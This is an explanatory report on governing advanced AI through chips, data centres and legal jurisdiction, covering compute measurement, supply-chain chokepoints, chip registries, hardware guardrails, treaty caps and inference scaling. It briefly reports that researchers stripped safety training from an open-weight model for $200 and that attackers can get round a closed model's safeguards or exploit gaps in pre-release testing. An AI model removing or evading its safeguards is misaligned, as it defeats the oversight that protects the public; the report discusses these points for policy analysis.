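# Compute Access and Jurisdiction as Levers for Governing Advanced AI

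## What compute, system-level capability and jurisdiction mean

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), or the chips that supply it. The most capable AI runs on specialised chips that are housed in particular buildings, owned by particular companies and subject to particular laws. Compute governance means using control over those chips, or information about them, to pursue AI policy goals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) found that governments were already investing in national computing centres, subsidising researchers' access to chips, restricting chip exports to rivals and requiring developers to report very large training runs.

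Many of these rules apply to how a model is made. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the whole approach as governance of training and calls it incomplete. A finished model can do more when it has more computing power to run on, tools, and copies of itself to share the work. Some researchers and governments therefore argue that access to compute, and legal authority over where models run, matter more as capability depends more on the whole system and less on the trained model alone. The engineering part of this argument could be right even if the legal part is wrong, since running compute might add a great deal to what AI can do without any state managing to control who gets it.

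### Chips, data centres and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed it for computer graphics, but it also suits the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical structures behind current AI.

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a data center. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens them to a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, because a day has 86,400 seconds. The unit is slightly inexact because chips work faster when they store each number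 with fewer digits.

Figures from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, show how much compute advanced AI uses. xAI used around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train its model Grok 4. A 2024 iPad Pro performs about 3.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, so it would need about 400,000 years to do the same training, even if its memory could hold the model. Epoch AI puts the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas at 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate, the site could train Grok 4 in just under three days, though real training runs do not reach full speed.

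Abilene is a data centre, a group of buildings that holds computers together with their power supply, cooling and network cables. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. The complete site will need roughly as much electricity as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by Axel Campos and Ben Cottier, found that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counts about 15 million "H100-equivalents" delivered to customers worldwide by late 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit), with about 15% of them in 13 large American sites.

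Many AI developers rent the chips they use from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China. Compute access therefore means the practical ability to use chips, whether by owning them or by renting them remotely. Export lawyers call the latter "remote access", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, software or technology.

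### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights, to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this main stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model in a further stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers. After that, the weights usually stay fixed.

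Inference is running the finished model. Somebody sends a request, and the chips combine it with the weights to produce an output. One request uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but popular services handle so many requests that inference can use more compute in total. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

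Inference scaling means getting better results from the same model by using more compute on each task. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or it can make many attempts in parallel, with some procedure picking or combining the best. Inference compute therefore affects how capable a model is, as well as how many people can use it. For a long time, one could think of capability as settled by training alone.

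The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A system without step-by-step reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that two of them fit badly, and settled on the coffee bean. Such reasoning takes extra computation, but running older models for longer did not help much. It took new training methods to make models that could use the extra time.

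### From a model to a system

Suppose one model is given one job, finding a security flaw in a large program. In the simplest case, a user pastes in some code, and the model reads it and answers once, occupying a group of chips for, say, ten seconds.

Software around the same model can let it open other files, run the program, watch it crash, keep notes and try again. Such software is called a scaffold, and a model that pursues a goal through a scaffold is an agent. An agent that works for six hours uses about 2,000 times as much chip time as the single answer did. If a coordinating program starts 500 such agents, gives each a different part of the code and has some of them check what the others report, the total is about a million times the chip time of the single answer. These figures are illustrative. The weights are identical in all three cases, so anyone who examined the model alone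 would find no difference.

Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, is close to the middle case. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first agent of its type to discover a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, found no consistent boundary between a model and a system, and proposed one. A model consists of trained parameters (the weights and similar numbers) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other parts. Under these definitions,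 a database that a chatbot searches and the standing instructions that a company gives the chatbot are part of the system, while a small add-on of extra trained weights is part of the model. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system because it includes a chat window, web access and filters.

The distinction between a model and a system built on it has legal consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court found them at fault, not the maker of the underlying model.

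Their definition leaves out chips, which matter here because the 500 agents above cannot work without them. System-level capability is what a model can do together with its running compute, tools, surrounding software and other agents. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, classify improvements by source. *Inference gain* comes from more running compute, *systems gain* from scaffolds, tools and similar additions, and *asset gain* from something restricted, such as classified data. In practice the gains usually occur together, but the labels still help show where control over chips has the least effect. A secret data set improves a model whoever owns the hardware, and anyone can copy a good scaffold for free once its recipe is public.

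### A file that anyone can copy, chips that nobody can

A model's weights are numbers in a file, so whoever holds the file can copy it, send it abroad or post it online. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

Running the file, unlike storing it, occupies physical chips for as long as the model runs. Those chips may fill a data center hall in Texas or, for a small enough model, fit inside a laptop. Running more copies at once takes more chip time, and two users cannot both have the same slice of it. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for compute governance on this contrast between goods that people can share freely and hardware that they cannot.

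The chips are always in a physical location, but users rarely need to be near them. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York by cable, and about four times as long to reach Tokyo. A language model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. A customer in Tokyo would therefore hardly notice that the answer came from Texas. The model, its operator and its customers can easily be under three different governments.

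### Four grounds for claiming authority

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a person, company, object or activity. In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a company with a parent in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre operated by an American cloud provider. The company uses the chips to run a chatbot, which it sells to customers in Italy.

Malaysia can claim authority because the chips are on its soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the territorial principle and notes that governments invoke it more than any other for data centres. This principle favours the few states that host the hardware. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count of public cloud sites in which only 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those had infrastructure for training.

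International law lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, even for what they do abroad. The United States can therefore claim authority over the cloud provider, which is an American company. China can make the same kind of claim over the firm that rents the chips, through its parent company in Beijing. "Operator" can thus mean the business that runs the data center or the one that runs the model, and the two may be subject to different governments.

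The United States has a separate claim to jurisdiction, based on the technology in the chips. US export law can still apply to an item after it has left the country, and under a foreign direct product rule it can also cover goods made abroad with American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives the example of foreign chip factories that need a US licence before they supply certain Chinese firms. This authority attaches to the item itself, and neither the location of the chips nor the nationality of their owner obviously explains it.

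Finally, Italy can act because the company sells the service there. The territorial principle also covers conduct outside a state that has substantial effects inside it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in Italy over its handling of personal data, and lifted the bar after OpenAI, an American company, made additional disclosures.

One law can draw on several of these grounds. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or certain other countries. American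 authority here rests on the American technology in the chips, while the parent's address only determines whom the rule restricts.

Such claims often overlap, and they don't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government with a good legal claim may still fail to obtain data or stop a use of the chips, depending on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and the agreements between the states concerned.

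### Who holds which view

The older case for compute governance is that chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data, algorithms or trained models. Sastry and colleagues make this case most fully. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues themselves give as a reason for healthy suspicion in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. A newer group, including Goemans and colleagues and Ansari, wants policy to cover the running of models and the systems around them, as well as training. Richardson and colleagues focus on the companies that operate data centres, through which a state might govern chips outside its borders.

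Ansari's survey cites Hooker, who considers limits based on training compute shortsighted because the link between compute and risk keeps shifting, and Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control at a few cloud providers partly obsolete. Goemans and colleagues record a different objection, to their own position, that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold or amount of compute at run time can achieve. The newer view also has an internal difficulty. Ansari counts compressing capable models to run on consumer hardware among the ways capability is moving from training to use, but a model that runs on a laptop doesn't need a cloud provider.

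## The case for governing AI through computing hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because the most capable models depend heavily on it and governments can control it more easily than the other inputs to AI.

Advocates of compute governance support their case for the importance of compute by citing how quickly its use has grown. Over thirteen years, the computation behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors on its training task fall predictably as compute, data and model size grow. These laws are less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

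With most products, regulators restrict harmful uses or make the manufacturer pay for damage. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI but think they would fail against the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy, especially after someone has stolen the weights. Even a small deployment could also cause great harm. If a model designs a dangerous virus for one user, that user can pass the design to anyone. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to check models at training as well as regulating their use, because training needs far more hardware than running a single copy. Their argument depends on an inspector being able to recognise a dangerous model at that stage.

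### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Large AI clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large power connection. The same paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A determined state could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images of a data centre don't show whether it is training a model or hosting websites.

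Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can stop other people from using them, most crudely by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can control access to algorithms or model weights in this way once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Inspectors can count chips and measure each chip's speed, memory and connections. They have no comparable way to measure researchers' talent, since citation counts differ between fields and favour older people. Even outsiders can make rough estimates of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, with OpenAI using 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so a regulator who monitored only those five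 would miss most of the hardware.

Such estimates are too imprecise for verifying an arms-control treaty, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the chips that Google designs for itself. That range spans 1.4 million, more than the total for all Chinese owners, which is a little over a million. Compute can be counted precisely enough for a treaty only if someone can enter the data centers or see the sales records.

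The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. Using their own judgement rather than measurements, Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs to AI and against the finished model as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
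| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

### The supply chain, from lithography to the cloud

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, and it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028. A regulator could easily track 17 machines a quarter. However,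 Sastry and colleagues mention a view that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, at a significant loss of efficiency.

Most chip companies then pay another company to manufacture their designs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took a record 72.5% of this contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives Samsung of South Korea 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover every kind of contract-made chip, including simple ones for managing power, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of contract production in the most advanced classes in 2020. SMIC's sales grew 20% in one quarter of 2026, though that figure doesn't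 show how many advanced AI chips the company can make.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 58% three months earlier, with Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. These rounded shares leave no room for a fourth supplier. The ranking can shift quickly, but a regulator would still have to deal with only three companies.

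Chip design has become less concentrated than the 2024 argument implies. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%, but that figure leaves out companies that design other kinds of chip for their own use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute, most of it in chips Google designed. Nvidia still supplies most of the AI compute at the other large American cloud companies. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. A new designer still needs a factory that can make its chips, so competition in design reduces concentration in the supply chain less than a second manufacturer as capable as TSMC would.

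At the end of the supply chain, a few companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so two of the world's best-known AI developers depend on companies that could, in principle, cut off their access.

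Market figures for 2025 and 2026 generally support the claim that the chip supply chain is concentrated, most clearly in lithography and fabrication. But the chokepoints are spread across the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a government that wants to use all of them needs the other governments to cooperate.

### What governments could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that compute can give a government: learning who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influencing who gets the means to do so (allocation), and preventing or punishing violations of its rules (enforcement).

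An international chip registry would improve visibility by showing who has AI chips, though not what they are doing with them. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the records for missing chips. Each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to forge, although in 2024 nobody had settled how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. So few factories can make these chips that it would be very difficult to set up secret production of unregistered ones. Rival states could benefit greatly from accurate counts of each other's chips. During the Cold War, American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, which created political pressure for a bigger American arsenal.

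The most ambitious idea for allocation is a compute reserve. One government, or a group of them, would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price, then sell or rent them out at a chosen pace. The reserve's managers would review the safety evidence about every six months. If AI was moving too fast for society to adapt, they might fill only half of each order and perhaps rent out the remaining chips for low-risk work. Oil reserves and central banks are rough precedents, but chips, unlike oil, lose much of their value in storage as better ones arrive. The reserve would probably raise prices for everyone, and it would give its managers a say over the progress of a whole technology, which societies rarely give to officials.

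For enforcement, Sastry and colleagues look to guardrails that manufacturers would build into the chips themselves. These would travel with the hardware wherever it went and whoever owned it. They sketch several designs:

- **A limit on networking.** A chip would exchange data at full speed with a small set of approved partners and only slowly with any others. Its owner could not combine thousands of such chips into one efficient training cluster.
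- **A licence that expires.** A small processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate, which the regulator would renew from time to time. Without a valid certificate the chip would slow down or stop.
- **Shared control.** The chip would start a very large job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. American nuclear weapons have comparable locks, which need more than one authorised person to open them.

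A limit on networking between chips that blocked the training of a large model might barely slow AI agents running as copies of a finished model. Training requires constant traffic among thousands of chips, but five hundred copies, each on its own small group of chips, need very little traffic between the groups.

Sastry and colleagues called these mechanisms highly speculative. A hacker could also find and use a remote off-switch, disrupting any hospital or power company that relies on the chips. US officials asked for public comment on technical limits of this kind when they revised their chip export rules. But Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that chips with the networking limit did not exist, though someone could potentially develop them.

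### Caps by treaty

The boldest proposals would use control of computing hardware to enforce an international limit on AI training. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A much more detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

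The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This ceiling is far below current practice, since training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate ban on post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and says that chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent. People could keep using existing models.

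Some arithmetic shows how the two limits fit together. Sastry and colleagues assume in one of their own estimates that an H100 has a top speed of 990 trillion operations per second and achieves 30% of it in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would need about 24 days to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly seven years to reach the ban. A cheat with a legal, unwatched cluster could therefore do a small forbidden job in less than a month, but would need great patience for a large one. (Less precise numbers would shorten both times.)

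This protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues infer from past trends that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years at that pace, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about nine months instead of seven years. So the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, and verifies compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the relevant skills. Sastry and colleagues preferred to target chips partly because privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far a state can govern talent, but a cap meant to last for decades leads back to governing talent.

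The draft also depends on timing, because it aims to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could already cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. They see early signs of trouble in inference scaling. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and proposes an international agency to oversee both the training and the running of AI. Hardware would report its computation directly to the agency, which could lower a set limit as algorithms improve. That would cover more of what a system can do, but it would also subject far more everyday activity to inspection.

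Supporters of such treaties often draw an analogy with uranium. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with enrichment plants, since both are expensive bottlenecks that inspectors can watch. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59. In other respects AI seems harder to control. Chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and someone who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

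A registry of new chips would miss the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies track those down through sales records, power consumption and short-notice inspections. MIRI argues that a coalition need not include every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud. That is plausible for a coalition that includes the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, given their roles in the chip supply chain. But Scher and colleagues say the political will to form one does not yet exist.

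### Dangers, safeguards and who holds the switch

Some dangerous AI needs very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues also report that researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. A chip registry would not reveal either project. Sastry and colleagues concede this and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They propose using the larger and more governable machines to build defences, for instance against cyberattacks and new diseases, while compute controls delay the threats.

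That is a reasonable plan where defenders gain more from extra compute than attackers do. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will always be true and give biological weapons as a possible exception. For small models, then, the reply relies on the hope that defences will be good enough, and it doesn't make controls on compute any more effective.

The proposed safeguards do best on privacy, mainly because they exclude consumer hardware and ordinary chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They also calculate that renting the compute for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 US order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, would have cost at least $100 million. Rules at that scale affect a few large companies and almost no one's private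 life. But this protection depends on keeping the threshold high. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI itself compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has, so a treaty with a threshold at that level would bring inspectors into academic research.

Companies also worry about secrecy, since a regulator's records of who is training which models would be an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators collect little information and guard it well. They also hope for technology, a research goal in 2024, that would tell the regulator only whether a company is complying. If someone builds it and it resists tampering, it would address most of this concern.

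The hardest objection is that whoever can grant or refuse compute gains power over the economy, and over political life as well if AI becomes important enough. Officials could use that power against critics, and large companies could shape the rules to hurt smaller rivals. Heim and colleagues even say that "some things are better ungoverned". But leaving compute in private hands also leaves power concentrated, because five companies already own 71% of the hardware. Public rules might check those companies' power or add the state's power to it.

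Sastry and colleagues propose to guard against abuse with legal limits on what regulators may demand, public consultation, whistleblower protection, independent inspectors and court review. These measures protect a company in a dispute with its own government in a country with independent judges. They do little for a foreign state that cannot buy chips, and nothing for citizens of a state that adopts the registry without court review. Two other safeguards are even weaker against abuse. Regulators would review their rules at least once a year, which keeps a threshold up to date but leaves the same people in charge. They would also reserve controls for harms too great to compensate afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security, but the government that wants the control would usually decide what counts as a threat to national security.

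Scher and colleagues grant that a state could misuse central data centres, monitoring and the tracking of researchers. Without an agreement, though, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Anyone who shares that forecast has a strong reason to accept the lesser concentration of power under an agreement. Others will find the comparison weak and the draft's powers severe, since it gives two governments vetoes over the rest of the world's AI training and lets members attack data centres as a last resort. The vetoes would stop Washington or Beijing from turning the system against the other, but smaller countries would have no such protection unless the council admitted them.

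## The case that compute access matters more as capability moves to the whole system

Chip registries and training caps mostly act on a model during its development. They work best if inspectors can tell then what the model will later be able to do. Goemans and colleagues use the term "model-level governance" for measures that depend on a model's tested abilities, such as extra security for one that could help with cyberattacks. Such measures are based on the assumption that training compute and data determine most of what a model can do.

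The case for paying more attention to compute access starts from the claim that part of a model's capability depends on the chips available when it runs. If so, whoever supplies or withholds those chips has some control over what the model can do, even if somebody else trained it.

### What tests before release can miss

Before releasing a model, developers try to draw out its most dangerous abilities, a process called elicitation. The results are only useful if testers get about as much out of the model as later users will. Goemans and colleagues think this match is becoming harder to achieve because of "non-model gains", improvements that come neither from pre-training (the main stage of training) nor from the standard refinements after it. The three main types are inference gain, systems gain and asset gain, and testers can miss each one for a different reason.

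Pre-release tests miss the gains from running a model for longer because those gains are expensive to measure. A tester with hundreds of problems might allow the model an hour on each, while an attacker with one valuable target can pay for a month. Techniques for using the extra time also keep improving after release. An attacker could apply them to a closed model after getting round its safeguards, or could avoid the safeguards by running an open-weight model for longer. These gains are fairly easy to forecast, though, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between performance and the compute used to run a model.

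Systems gain is harder to forecast because people can build so many different systems around one model. Most add little, but a few add a lot, and outsiders may find a good scaffold that the developer never tried. Goemans and colleagues cite the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. They also expect forecasting to get harder as models improve. Simple aids add little to a strong model, but a complicated arrangement of agents and tools can add more to a strong model than to a weak one.

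With asset gain, the testers don't have the asset. A government might combine a model with undisclosed software flaws, data on unpublished pathogens or its own decryption keys. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. But few actors hold such assets, so this gap in testing is narrower than the others.

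They expect more gaps later. A model that controls a robot can do physical harm that a text-only test would not reveal. A model that keeps learning after release may no longer be the one the developer tested. When millions of people use the same few models, a small flaw can have large combined effects that nobody could observe in a single copy.

Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving from asking what a model can do to asking what an actor with given resources could get from it in a given time. Their taxonomy is relevant to chip access because compute is one of those resources. But only inference gain comes directly from using more chips, so the taxonomy gives a strong reason to doubt tests of the model alone and a weaker reason to concentrate on compute.

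### Who holds the weights and who has the chips

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives the clearest version of the argument about access in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He considers a future in which training compute grows slowly and most new performance comes from compute used while the model runs (inference compute). In that case, he argues, it matters less who has the weights and more who can obtain inference compute.

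One consequence is that a developer must run fewer copies of a model or run them more slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute to reach the desired performance, chips that could have run two million copies can run only 20,000. The developer could instead keep all two million and run each at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of a human, so the slowed copies would work at human pace or below it. Ord sees an advantage in this, because the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread.

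The effect on the value of the weights depends on how much somebody wants to use the model. Ord gives rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class: 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one) and 1,000 tokens per answer. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives approximations of about six operations per parameter per token for training and about two for running the model. Training this model therefore takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and one answer takes 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The table applies these figures to a busy service that gives 100 billion answers and to somebody who has only 100 hard questions. The last column shows the share of the total computation that a thief would avoid by stealing the weights instead of training the model.

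| Use of the model | Tokens per answer | Running compute (FLOP) | Share of total compute that theft avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion answers | 1,000 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 23% |
| 100 billion answers | 100,000 | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.3% |
| 100 answers | 100,000 | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Over 99.999% |

If inference scales up 100-fold, stealing the weights saves the busy service almost nothing, because it still has to find nearly all the compute. For the same reason, open-weight models become less attractive to heavy users. But the person with 100 questions avoids needing nearly all of that compute. Ord himself makes this exception, noting that somebody seeking information for a biological or chemical weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, and that inference scaling increases the number of models that can reach it. His claim that the weights matter less therefore holds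 for mass use, but not for some of the small jobs that most worry safety researchers.

Running compute also makes users less equal. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, uses Andy Warhol's observation that the president and a man on the street corner drink the same Coca-Cola. AI services used to be similar, because a small subscription bought roughly the best model available. Now a customer can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy question. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most running compute.

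Even paying customers sometimes cannot get enough compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude who reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold. The demand figure is based on imperfect proxies, such as Google's traffic. If both rates are right, demand roughly triples relative to supply each year. Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

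For any particular task, however, the advantage of having more compute may be brief. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to related work by Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years. Access to compute would then determine who can do the task first and how long it takes others to follow, but it would not exclude them permanently.

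Developers can also put the gains back into the weights by letting a model reason at length and then training a new model to produce equally good answers quickly, a step known as distillation. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle many times. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves before each turn, and the developers trained the network to predict what the search would choose. The final version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength with search and 3,055 without it, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. The weights alone had reached professional level, although more than 2,000 points still depended on compute during play. Ord was unsure whether the full cycle would work for language models. If it does, much of the capability that developers gain from running compute will end up in the weights,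 which can be stolen.

### Exchanging training compute for running compute

Ord suggests that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> if it were given 10,000 times more inference compute. The higher figure is well above the thresholds in European and Californian law.

The example relies on Ord's claim that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four tenfold increases, so this multiplier applies four times. At the low end, the gain equals that from 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, times as much pre-training, and the model performs like one trained with about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the high end, the gain equals that from 10,000 times as much pre-training, which brings the equivalent to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Ord's figure of 10<sup>27</sup> is near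 the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Two other estimates give similar results. Forethought's rule of thumb counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. The 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold steps, which count as 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training and give about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined more recent models and found that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference. Applying that rate to the whole 10,000-fold increase gives about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

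The calculation is sound, but it assumes the rate holds for all four steps. Villalobos and Atkinson, whose work Ord cites for the rate, did not expect that for most tasks. They thought extra inference could usually reduce training compute by a factor of about 10, or about 100 on tasks that break into easier steps. Reductions by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 appeared only where a computer could check answers with little compute and the model could make many attempts, as with formal proofs or programs with automatic tests. Those reductions took 100,000 to a million times as much inference.

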